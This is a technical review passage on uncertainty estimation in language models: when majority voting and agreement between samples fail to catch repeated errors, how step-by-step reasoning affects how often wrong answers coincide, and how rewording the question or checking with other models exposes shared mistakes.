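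Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, studied when majority voting does harm, using the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question at temperature 0.7 from each of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The majority answer was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

Voting nevertheless raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. When a model favours a wrong answer, a single sample usually has little chance of being right, so voting usually lowers accuracy only slightly on that question. Large gains on a few other questions can outweigh many of these small losses.

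Voting lowers accuracy on a large share of questions, mostly because the questions are hard. The majority answer was wrong on 63% of questions for Qwen and 69% for Llama, only slightly more than the share that voting made worse. Most of the difference should be questions where the right answer hardly ever appeared, so there was little or no accuracy to lose.

Bahuguna also tested whether agreement could show when to take a larger vote. The rule drew eight samples and accepted their most common answer if at least 75% agreed. Otherwise, it took a vote over 64. Its accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, within 0.2 percentage points of always voting over 64, and it used 37% fewer samples for Qwen and 29% fewer for Llama. Choosing the best sample size for each question would have raised accuracy to about 49% and 44%, although these ceilings are somewhat inflated because Bahuguna used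 the same samples to choose the size and to measure accuracy.

Bahuguna could not identify why the rule failed, but its design explains much of the result. When six of eight samples agree, the rule accepts their answer, which a vote over 64 samples would nearly always choose too. Otherwise, the rule uses the 64-sample vote. Either way, it returns the model's most common answer, even when that answer is wrong.

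Agreement was also a poor guide to which favourites were wrong. These are the shares of majority answers that were right:

| Agreement rate | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 34% of 56 | 30% of 79 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 28% of 83 | 33% of 84 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 53% of 59 | 29% of 35 |

Qwen's answers were somewhat more accurate when its samples agreed strongly, but Llama's were not. Llama's single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Its highest-agreement group had only 35 questions, and the Wilson interval for accuracy in that group runs from 16% to 45%, so the data don't show that Llama is less accurate when its samples agree.

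Token probabilities also did not help to choose between conflicting answers to a question. In new samples from Qwen, Bahuguna compared the probability of the model's final answer letter with that of the next most likely letter. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the odds typically favored the final letter by hundreds of millions to one. The text the model had written before the letter had already almost determined the choice.

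### Unanimous errors in more accurate models

Errors are much rarer on easier questions, but some still repeat. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 TriviaQA questions. They drew three more answers to each question and counted how many matched the original. All three extra answers repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

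With so few errors, the Wilson interval for the share of mistakes that were repeated runs from 19% to 73% for DeepSeek and from 7% to 59% for Sonnet. The chance that a unanimous answer is wrong can be estimated more precisely. Meyer and colleagues report a Brier score for DeepSeek's agreement which implies that at most 15 of its right answers were not unanimous. At least 75 right answers were therefore unanimous, so 4% to 5% of all its unanimous answers were wrong.

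Their checks of the answer key matter as much as the result. Automatic grading had marked four of DeepSeek's right answers and three of Sonnet's as wrong, for instance because the model wrote "Hazell" and the key had "James Hazell". They also removed one disputed question. A right answer graded as wrong looks exactly like a self-consistent error, because the model repeats it every time. As models get more accurate, such grading mistakes can make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

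*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, each with five options. GPT-5 gave the same answer in all five samples on 92.8% of questions, and its majority answer was right on 99.0%. The majority answer was therefore wrong on ten questions, so at most about 1% of its unanimous answers were wrong. The same calculation gives upper limits of 1.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.

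Ku describes the remaining errors as deterministic, meaning that the model usually repeats them in all five samples. This description is too strong for GPT-5, because the majority vote was right on 18 of the 28 questions that its first sample got wrong.

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) had language models label legal documents repeatedly. One model, Astra, gave the same label every time for 28 of 30 items, and six of those 28 labels were wrong.

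### Why the error rates differ so much

These are the results for which both the overall error rate and the error rate under agreement are known or can be calculated:

| Model and questions | What counts as agreement | Wrong overall | Wrong when answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, law school admission test | 5 of 5 samples | 1% | At most 1% |
| DeepSeek Flash, TriviaQA | 3 of 3 extra samples | 9% | 4–5% |
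| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | Score of 0.8 over 4 versions | 9% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPQA Diamond | 80% of 10 samples | 37% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, GPQA Diamond | 80% of 10 samples | 42% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, GPQA Diamond | 80% of 50 samples | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA Diamond | 80% of 50 samples | 52% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 75% of 64 samples | 63% | 47% |
| Llama-3-8B, GPQA Diamond | 75% of 64 samples | 69% | 71% |

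The right-hand column depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the overall error rate, *w* the share of wrong answers that show high agreement, and *r* the share of right answers that do. The share of high-agreement answers that are wrong is then

*ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*).

In the finance data, *w* is 0.60 and *r* is 0.93. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, they are fairly similar, at 0.71 and 0.83, but the error rate is 52%, compared with 8.7% in the finance data. If GPT-4.1 kept its own *w* and *r* but had the finance error rate, 7.5% of its high-agreement answers would be wrong instead of 48%. Difficulty therefore accounts for most of the gap between the two studies, even though they measured agreement differently.

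The formula also shows why agreement can be informative on average and still give little reassurance. High agreement multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *r*/*w*, which is 1.5 in the finance data, 1.2 for GPT-4.1 and about 0.9 for Llama-3-8B. Disagreement can change the odds much more, dividing them by more than five in the finance data. Much of semantic entropy's AUROC of 0.76 to 0.79 in earlier studies probably comes from spotting doubtful answers rather than confirming good ones.

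The number of possible answers also matters. A model that guesses on a four-option question can easily favour one wrong letter, whereas wrong guesses are less likely to coincide on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 mini's correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.52 to 0.59 on AIME when it answered directly, compared with 0.26 to 0.35 on GPQA Diamond. But wrong answers can also coincide on open-ended questions. On FinQA, where models calculate a number from a table, 83% of the errors were consistent, compared with 48% to 60% on the finance exams. The study seems to have matched FinQA's numerical answers more loosely, which may explain part of the difference.

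### How far the results reach newer models

The worst figures come from small or older models on questions those models often got wrong, so they don't indicate error rates for current models on ordinary questions. The results for GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 suggest that unanimous answers are usually right when a model rarely makes mistakes.

The share of errors that repeat does not appear to be disappearing. It rose with model size in both families that Tan and colleagues tested and was 60% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 combined, although the studies used different tests. If a model had the finance study's values of *w* and *r* and got half of its questions wrong, the formula implies that about 39% of its high-agreement answers would be wrong. People are more likely to give questions this hard to a strong model, and less likely to have an answer key for them.

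## Does step-by-step reasoning make wrong answers agree more?

Leading models now often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. This could make agreement between samples more informative, because each sample reasons differently and should make different mistakes. But if different chains of reasoning often lead to the same wrong answer, reasoning could make agreement more misleading.

Comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones can't establish whether step-by-step reasoning makes wrong answers agree more, because the two kinds also differ in training data, post-training, tokenizer and size. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports that Bahuguna tried to avoid this problem by switching reasoning on and off in one hosted model. The provider accepted the setting but ignored it, so the output was the same either way.

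### One set of weights, two modes

Althoubi used Qwen3, an open-weight family from Alibaba that can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. A setting in the prompt template switches between the two modes without changing the weights. Althoubi ran the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions in both modes, along with two Olmo 3 Think models, which always reason, and two Gemma 3 models, which had no reasoning training. Counting each Qwen3 mode separately, there were eight models, and each answered 1,171 problems eight times at temperature 0.6, for 74,944 samples in total. The problems came from three maths sets with open answers (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice sets (GPQA Diamond, with four options, and MMLU-Pro, with ten).

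The collision index is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If *n* of the samples are wrong and *n*ₐ of those give the wrong answer *a*, the index is

*C* = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

Suppose three of eight samples are right, four give 12 and one gives 15. The five wrong samples form 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs, of which 4 × 3 = 12 match, so the index is 12/20, or 0.6. If the five had split 2, 2 and 1 among three wrong answers, the index would be 4/20, or 0.2. The formula never pairs a sample with itself, so it is correct on average even with few samples, unlike plug-in entropy.

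Althoubi averaged the index over all problems with at least two wrong samples:

| Problems | Qwen3 size | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Rise | Rise on shared problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.130 | 0.084 |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 | 0.190 | 0.156 |
| AIME | 8B | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.122 | 0.134 |
| AIME | 32B | 0.096 | 0.193 | 0.097 | 0.095 |
| AMC | 8B | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.035 | 0.135 |
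| AMC | 32B | 0.163 | 0.594 | 0.431 | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.121 | 0.129 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.609 | 0.744 | 0.135 | 0.097 |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.147 | 0.124 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.590 | 0.771 | 0.181 | 0.088 |

With reasoning on, the index rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. But the models also make fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so the index is then averaged over fewer and harder problems. On MATH-500, the 8B model had at least two wrong samples on 25 problems with reasoning on and 117 with it off. The last column therefore uses only problems where both modes had at least two wrong samples. On these problems, the index rose in all nine comparisons, by a median of 0.124. Althoubi dropped the tenth because only seven problems qualified.

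If the switch made no difference, the probability of ten rises out of ten would be 1 in 1,024. That figure assumes ten independent comparisons, but both sizes of Qwen3 answered the same problems. If their results always moved together, there would be only five independent comparisons and the probability would be 1 in 32. The individual comparisons are also noisy. On the shared problems, only three of the nine 95% intervals exclude zero, although Althoubi reports four in the caption.

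Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of the rise, even on shared problems, because a model with reasoning on may repeatedly give a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. Ding suspected such mistakes in the GPQA Diamond key.

Althoubi also reports that reasoning roughly halved the number of distinct answers on the maths sets, but this is weaker evidence that wrong answers agree more. On AIME, the 8B model's count fell from 292 to 143, while its wrong answers fell from about 540 to about 140. Fewer mistakes would probably have reduced the number of distinct answers anyway.

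Qwen3 still reasons when its reasoning setting is off. The 8B model averaged 1,674 tokens per problem in that mode, compared with 7,066 with reasoning on. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) concludes that models with this setting only partly suppress their reasoning, and *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports that a judge found implicit reasoning in Qwen3-8B's "off" responses on three benchmarks. Althoubi's experiment therefore compares long reasoning with short reasoning. Post-training may also have taught the model to behave differently in each mode, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

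The other models partly support the result. On MATH-500, the index was between 0.48 and 0.71 for the four reasoning models and between 0.30 and 0.44 for the other four. On the multiple-choice sets, the two groups overlapped. Gemma 3 27B, for example, had a higher index on GPQA Diamond than either Olmo model.

### Why majority voting did not suffer

If wrong answers agree more often, majority voting should be less accurate. In the example with three right samples out of eight, the vote is wrong if four of the wrong samples agree, but right if the wrong ones split 2, 2 and 1. The split makes no difference when five or more samples are right, because the vote is then always right, or when none are, because it is then always wrong.

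With reasoning on, how the wrong answers split also matters on fewer problems. Althoubi counted the problems on which fewer than half the samples, or none, were right. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of such problems fell from 37% with reasoning off to 14% with it on, a factor of 2.7. The factor ranged from 1.4 on GPQA Diamond to 6.5 on AMC.

Voting did seem to work less well with reasoning on for problems where one to three of the eight samples were correct. For the 8B model, it chose the correct answer on 6.7% of these problems with reasoning on and 13.0% with reasoning off. For the 32B model, the figures were 14.9% and 20.1%. Few problems fell in this range, and Althoubi treats the result as only suggestive.

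The overall gain from voting looks much smaller with reasoning on, but this is misleading. A model that already gets 95% right can gain at most 5 percentage points. These are the results on MATH-500:

| Qwen3 model | One sample | Majority of eight | Gain (points) | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, reasoning off | 84.4% | 89.4% | 5.0 | 32% |
| 8B, reasoning on | 94.8% | 96.4% | 1.6 | 31% |
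| 32B, reasoning off | 85.4% | 89.8% | 4.4 | 30% |
| 32B, reasoning on | 95.8% | 97.0% | 1.2 | 29% |

Across all eight models, the reasoning models and the others each averaged about 25% of the possible gain on MATH-500. On the other four benchmarks combined, the reasoning models achieved 16% and the others 9%.

The close match on MATH-500 is partly luck, because the one-sample figures seem to use a single draw per problem. If we use average accuracy over all eight draws, voting achieves 16% of the possible gain for the 8B model with reasoning on and 32% with it off, compared with 26% and 27% for the 32B model. With reasoning on, the vote gets only three to five more of the 500 problems right than an average sample does, so we can't tell from these data whether voting is equally efficient in both modes.

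### Can confidence break the tie?

If wrong answers coincide, a vote might still succeed by giving more weight to the samples that look most reliable. Confidence-weighted voting does this by counting each sample in proportion to a score. For example, two samples with weights of 0.9 (1.8 in total) would outvote three with weights of 0.5 (1.5 in total).

Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes. Six used one signal each, such as the probability of the answer's tokens, the length of the response or the number of hedging words, and the seventh combined all six. Testing each on eight models and five benchmarks gave 280 combinations. If weighting had no effect, about 14 of the 280 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, but only five did. The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which allows for the number of tests, requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/280, or about 0.0002. The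 smallest was 0.016, so no combination significantly beat a plain majority.

The weighted and plain votes disagreed in only 1.5% of cases, and the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of those. Many tests therefore had too few disagreements to detect a small improvement. But even if the weighted vote had been right in every disagreement, average accuracy would have risen by at most 1.5 percentage points. The study did not test methods that discard low-confidence samples before voting.

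Althoubi also fitted a formula that predicts correctness from all six signals. In the 8B model, the weight on the answer's log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. Althoubi interprets this to mean that higher confidence predicts a wrong answer when the model reasons. The negative weight does not establish this, because it shows only what log-probability adds once agreement and the other four signals are known. Althoubi gives no interval for either weight, and the 32B model's weight was negative in both modes.

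Still, there is good evidence that reasoning makes answer probabilities less useful. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They suggest that, as in Bahuguna's samples, the reasoning settles the answer before the model writes it, so the answer's tokens are highly probable even when the answer is wrong. To test this, they blanked out every mention of the answer in the reasoning and recalculated the probabilities. They measured how well these probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 for answers given without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

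The size of this loss seems to depend on training. *When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) compared separately trained models on yes-or-no questions about objects in images. The entropy of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.90 for an ordinary Qwen3 model and 0.49 for its reasoning counterpart, but 0.72 for a reasoning model from the GLM family. Each figure is based on only 34 to 51 wrong answers.

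### Agreement in other models

Welch and colleagues come closest to repeating Althoubi's comparison on other models. They gave models the same questions with and without an instruction to reason step by step, keeping the weights fixed, and drew ten samples per question. They did not calculate how often wrong answers coincide, but they did test the discrimination of both agreement and answer probability. These are the scores for Qwen3-VL-8B on the same 0-to-1 scale:

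| Questions | Agreement, direct | Agreement, reasoning | Probability, direct | Probability, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| General knowledge (OK-VQA) | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Expert problems (MMMU-Pro) | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Visual maths (MathVista) | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

Reasoning made agreement a better guide to correctness on three of the four sets. The exception was naming pet breeds, where reasoning also lowered accuracy slightly. Welch and colleagues report the same trends for Gemma 3, InternVL3 and a larger Qwen3-VL model.

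Althoubi found the opposite, though the differences were smaller. With reasoning on, the AUROC of agreement on MATH-500 fell from 0.952 to 0.918 for the 8B model and from 0.956 to 0.939 for the 32B model. It also fell on MMLU-Pro, from 0.852 to 0.723 and from 0.868 to 0.771 respectively, but hardly changed on GPQA Diamond.

The two studies' results may differ because turning reasoning off meant different things in each. Welch and colleagues' models answered directly, whereas Qwen3 still wrote over a thousand tokens. Some reasoning may therefore make agreement between samples more informative, while much longer reasoning may undo part of that benefit. This explanation is tentative because the studies also used different models and questions.

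Reasoning can also raise agreement by making more of the samples correct. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. With reasoning on, Gemini and GPT-5 models gave the right answer in a larger share of their samples for the same question.

### Does longer reasoning narrow the answers further?

A model that reasons for longer than usual tends to give less consistent answers. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided models' errors into bias, which comes from consistently favouring a wrong answer, and variance, which comes from changing answers between runs. They drew at least 30 samples per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, and split each question's samples at the median reasoning length. On GPQA, variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, although accuracy was similar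 in both halves. Some of the variance came from using different worked examples in the prompt each time.

Giving the models a larger reasoning budget had a weaker, opposite effect, slightly reducing the share of error due to variance in every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long chain may therefore be a sign that the question is hard for the model, not the cause of the scattered answers.

Forcing a model to continue after it would naturally stop makes its answers much more varied. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) replaced the token that ends the reasoning with "Wait", sometimes repeatedly. On MATH-500, the entropy of a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, rose from 0.02 at its natural stopping point of about 2,700 tokens to 0.12 at 5,000 tokens and 3.0 at 16,000. Accuracy rose 1.5 percentage points from 83.2%, then fell to 78.3%. On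 GSM8K, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3%, then fell to 70.3%.

Ghosal and colleagues calculated those entropies by fixing one chain of reasoning and drawing several answers after it. The entropies therefore leave out disagreement between chains and are not directly comparable with the spread of ordinary repeated samples.

When a question has no single right answer, raising a model's reasoning effort has mixed effects on how much its answers agree. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) found that GPT-5's repeated scores for ideas agreed most at the minimal effort setting. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) found that more effort narrowed the spread of simulated survey answers from two OpenAI models.

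Some methods save computing time by interrupting a chain partway through and asking for several answers. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) did this with DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-8B, drawing eight continuations at each interruption. Entropy fell as the chain progressed and ended low whether the answer was right or wrong. Zhao found that entropy fell slightly more in total for wrong solutions (0.68) than for right ones (0.59), but the size of the fall did not significantly predict correctness.

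Agreement partway through a chain can also come from the way the question is asked. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) interrupted chains and asked for the answer in two different wordings. The two answers matched 45% of the time near the start and 87% near the end. A separate check looked at 134 cases where such answers agreed but were wrong. The model had settled on the wrong answer in only 25% of them and had not yet reached a conclusion in 57%, while the other 19% were artefacts of the answer format.

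## Do reworded questions and other models expose the errors that samples share?

More samples can't expose an error that every sample repeats, because they all come from the same wording and the same weights. To find such an error, the user has to change something the samples have in common. The smallest change is to reword the question. A bigger one is to have a second model check the answer or give its own. Each change can expose only the errors that depend on what was changed. Rewording may reveal an error caused by the original wording, but a model that has learned a falsehood will probably repeat it however the question is worded.

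### Rewording the question

A model's answer distribution can differ between two wordings of the same question, such as "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" Samples from one wording show only the variation within that wording. For numerical answers, the total variance splits exactly into two parts:

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *w*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *w*]),

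where *Y* is the answer and *w* the wording. The first part is the average variance within each wording, and the second is the variance between the wordings' averages. Suppose a model gives three estimates of a bridge's length for each of three wordings:

| Wording | Estimates (metres) | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 498, 500, 502 | 500 | 2.7 |
| B | 508, 510, 512 | 510 | 2.7 |
| C | 518, 520, 522 | 520 | 2.7 |

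The variance within wordings is 2.7, the variance between their averages is 66.7, and the total is 69.3. A user who sampled only wording A would see a standard deviation of 1.6 metres, compared with 8.3 metres for all nine estimates. Rewording the question exposes part of the error that samples of a single wording share. But if the bridge is really 540 metres long, the estimates from all three wordings also share an error that doesn't affect their spread.

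Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, applied this split to text. They represented each response as a point, with similar responses close together, and added up the variance over all the coordinates. They then tested how best to divide a fixed number of samples between wordings, using 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. These are the AUROC scores of the total variance for GPT-3.5:

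| Wordings × samples of each | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 6 | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| 6 × 1 | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| 1 × 12 | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.874 | 0.711 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.864 | 0.720 |

Sampling six wordings once each did at least as well as sampling one wording twelve times. Cox and colleagues also tried adding irrelevant tokens and changing the system instructions, but rewording helped most and did not lower accuracy. The scores measure only discrimination, though Cox and colleagues describe these gains as better calibration.

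The benefit depended on post-training. Cox and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, with twelve samples per question:

| Model and questions | One wording | Six wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Base, TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Chat, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Base, Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Chat, Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |

Rewording added little for the base model, but it closed about half of the gap between the chat model and the base model. Sampling a single prompt therefore seems riskier after post-training, because the samples may agree on an answer that the model would not give if the question were reworded. This evidence comes from only one pair of old models.

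Cox and colleagues also report that differences between wordings make up a larger share of the variance in the chat model, for example 38% against 34% on TriviaQA with two wordings. This is weaker evidence because their formula adds a small constant to avoid dividing zero by zero, which sets the share to 50% when all the responses are identical. If the chat model's samples were identical more often, that alone could have raised its average. With six wordings, where even a model that ignores wording would have a share of about 50%, the gap is less than one percentage point.

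Many errors persist when a question is reworded. In the finance study by Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, most wrong answers stayed consistent when the question was altered. Other changes to the prompt can catch other errors. When Ding reordered the options, for example, this exposed choices that depended on an option's position. A careless rewording can also change the question's meaning, so that the answers differ for reasons unrelated to the model's uncertainty.

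### Having a second model check the answer

A second model has different weights and usually different training data. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes SAC3, a 2023 method that checked for errors shared across samples by combining reworded questions with answers from another model.

Tan and colleagues, who defined self-consistent errors, built a cheaper check that doesn't require the second model to write anything. Their cross-model probe has three steps:

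1. A second model, the verifier, processes the question together with the first model's answer.
2. A probe, trained on labelled answers, turns the verifier's activations into an error score, *s*ᵥ.
3. The method combines this with the score from a probe on the first model's own activations, *s*ₘ, as (1 − *λ*)*s*ₘ + *λs*ᵥ. The weight *λ* is the one that works best on separate labelled questions.

The verifier was Qwen2.5-14B, or Llama 3.1 70B when Qwen2.5-14B had written the answers. These are the average AUROCs over four models and two datasets:

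| Probe | Self-consistent errors, own model | With verifier | Inconsistent errors, own model | With verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The verifier helped more on self-consistent errors, as it should if the two models have different blind spots. But a verifier could also help just by knowing more. Tan and colleagues tried four verifiers on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, where the model's own probe scored 0.825:

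| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |

With the two large verifiers, nearly all the gain came from the verifier alone. For Qwen2.5 72B, the best *λ* was 1, which gives the first model's activations no weight. The small verifiers are better evidence that different blind spots matter. Each did worse alone than the first model's own probe but still improved the combined score, and the one from a different family helped slightly more.

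### Comparing answers from several models

A user without labelled answers or access to activations can still compare what different models write. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measure the similarity *s* between two responses from their embeddings, and calculate

self-disagreement = 1 − average *s* between the model's own responses,

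cross-model disagreement = 1 − average *s* between its responses and other models' responses.

They call the model's self-disagreement aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is the cross-model disagreement minus the self-disagreement. Suppose *s* is 1 for matching answers and 0 for different ones. If a model always says Corinth, its self-disagreement is 0. If one of four other models also always says Corinth and the other three always say Olympia, the cross-model disagreement is 0.75, and all of it counts as epistemic uncertainty.

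Hamidieh and colleagues add the two kinds of uncertainty to get their final score. Self-disagreement cancels out of that sum, leaving only the cross-model disagreement. The method therefore compares a model's samples with other models' answers instead of with each other, although the score still reflects how much the samples vary.

They tested the method on five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers, with 100 questions from each of ten datasets. Both scores used ten responses per question, either all from one model or two from each of the five. These are AUROCs averaged over the five models for seven of the datasets, with the number of wrong answers calculated from each model's accuracy:

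| Questions | Self-disagreement | Cross-model disagreement | Wrong answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.58 | 0.73 | 29–42 |
| CoQA | 0.66 | 0.80 | 3–7 |
| German–English translation | 0.74 | 0.87 | 3–9 |
| Natural Questions | 0.68 | 0.73 | 40–63 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.82 | 35–50 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.65 | 31–65 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.53 | 0.56 | 20–35 |

The gain on HotpotQA is the most convincing of the large ones, because the CoQA and translation scores depend on only a few wrong answers per model. The result is weakest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where both scores are close to chance. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of acceptable answers to those questions. Another possible reason is that models trained on similar text have learned the same misconceptions.

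On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, cross-model disagreement raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Other models were most useful when a model's own samples agreed. Among the 5% of responses with the least self-disagreement, the wrong ones still had significantly higher epistemic uncertainty than the right ones. Systems that consult another model only when the samples disagree therefore skip the check where it would help most.

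Disagreement from weaker models can also make right answers look uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B was the most accurate of the five models on GSM8K, where its AUROC fell from 0.73 with self-disagreement to 0.63 with cross-model disagreement. Cross-model disagreement works best when the models tend to get the same questions right and each question has only one right answer.

In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) pool samples from several models and calculate the semantic entropy of the pool. If all 20 samples from one model are "Corinth" and all 20 from another are "Olympia", each model's entropy is zero, but the pool's entropy is 0.69 nats.

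They formed teams from 15 models and tested them on 11 tasks, drawing about 40 samples per question whether from a team or a single model. In 586 teams of strong, similarly capable models, AUROC was on average 1.8% higher than for the team's best member and 5.6% higher than for its median member. The median is the fairer comparison for a user who doesn't know which model is best. Pooling beat the best member in 92% of these teams, but the teams share the same few models, so these results are far from independent. Among teams chosen only for having similarly capable members, including weak ones, pooling beat the best member in 68%, partly because weak models more often disagreed with right answers.

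### Do different models make different mistakes?

All these methods rely on different models making different errors. Encouragingly, Tan and colleagues found that on questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, seem to find the opposite. They compared over 350 models, mostly using answers from two public leaderboards. On the first, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, versus 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the second leaderboard, where 349 models answered questions with up to ten options, the figure was 42%, versus 13% at random.

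Models from different companies can make nearly the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, even after allowing for developer. On the four-option questions, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others on errors about 5 percentage points more often, while having the same developer added only 2 points. The accuracy effect may arise partly because the questions that strong models still get wrong have an especially tempting wrong option.

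The 60% and the 9.6% have different denominators. Kim and colleagues' regressions also estimate how often a typical pair from different companies agrees on all questions (69%) and on questions that at least one of the two got wrong (24%). Together, the three figures imply roughly this breakdown of 100 four-option questions:

| Outcome for two models | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 59 |
| Only one right | 24.5 |
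| Both wrong, same option | 10 |
| Both wrong, different options | 6.5 |

Both models are wrong on 16.5 questions and choose the same option on 10 of them, which gives the 60%. Tan and colleagues started from all of one model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the other model got right. In this table, each model is wrong on about 29 questions, and the other model makes the same mistake on 10 of them (34%).

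Several differences could explain the rest of the gap between 34% and 9.6%. Tan and colleagues counted an error as shared only if Llama made it consistently. Their questions were open-ended, so there were more ways to be wrong. Llama 3.1 70B is also the stronger model, with about half as many errors as Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA. The 9.6% comes from a single pair of models, so it may not hold for others.

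Users benefit more from knowing how often an answer is wrong when two models agree on it. In the table, the models agree on 69 questions and are wrong on 10 of those, or 14%, compared with 29% for either model alone. Accepting only the agreed answers therefore halves the error rate but leaves 31 questions unresolved. If the two models' errors were independent, and each model spread its errors evenly over the three wrong options, only about 5% of the agreed answers would be wrong.

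Till and colleagues found that teams of stronger models gained more reliably from pooling, although Kim and colleagues' result suggests that they should gain less. Till and colleagues suggest that this is because a strong model's own samples also repeat its errors more, which gives other models more to correct.

### Costs, and the errors that remain

| Method | Extra computing | Other requirements | Errors it misses |
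|---|---|---|---|
| More samples | One response per sample | None | Any that the model always repeats |
| Rewording | None beyond ordinary sampling, except to write the rewordings | Rewordings that keep the meaning | Those the model makes in every wording |
| Cross-model probe | One pass through the verifier | Labelled answers and access to activations | Those that leave no usable trace in either model's activations |
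| Answers from several models | None beyond ordinary sampling, if the models split the samples | Models of similar ability | Those the models share |

The probe takes little compute because the verifier can process a finished answer all at once, whereas writing a response takes a separate step for each token. Tan and colleagues say that earlier cross-model methods need 10 to 20 extra responses per question. But Hamidieh and colleagues, and Till and colleagues, obtained their gains without increasing the total number of responses. Splitting the samples among models can save money when some of the models are cheaper than the user's first choice.

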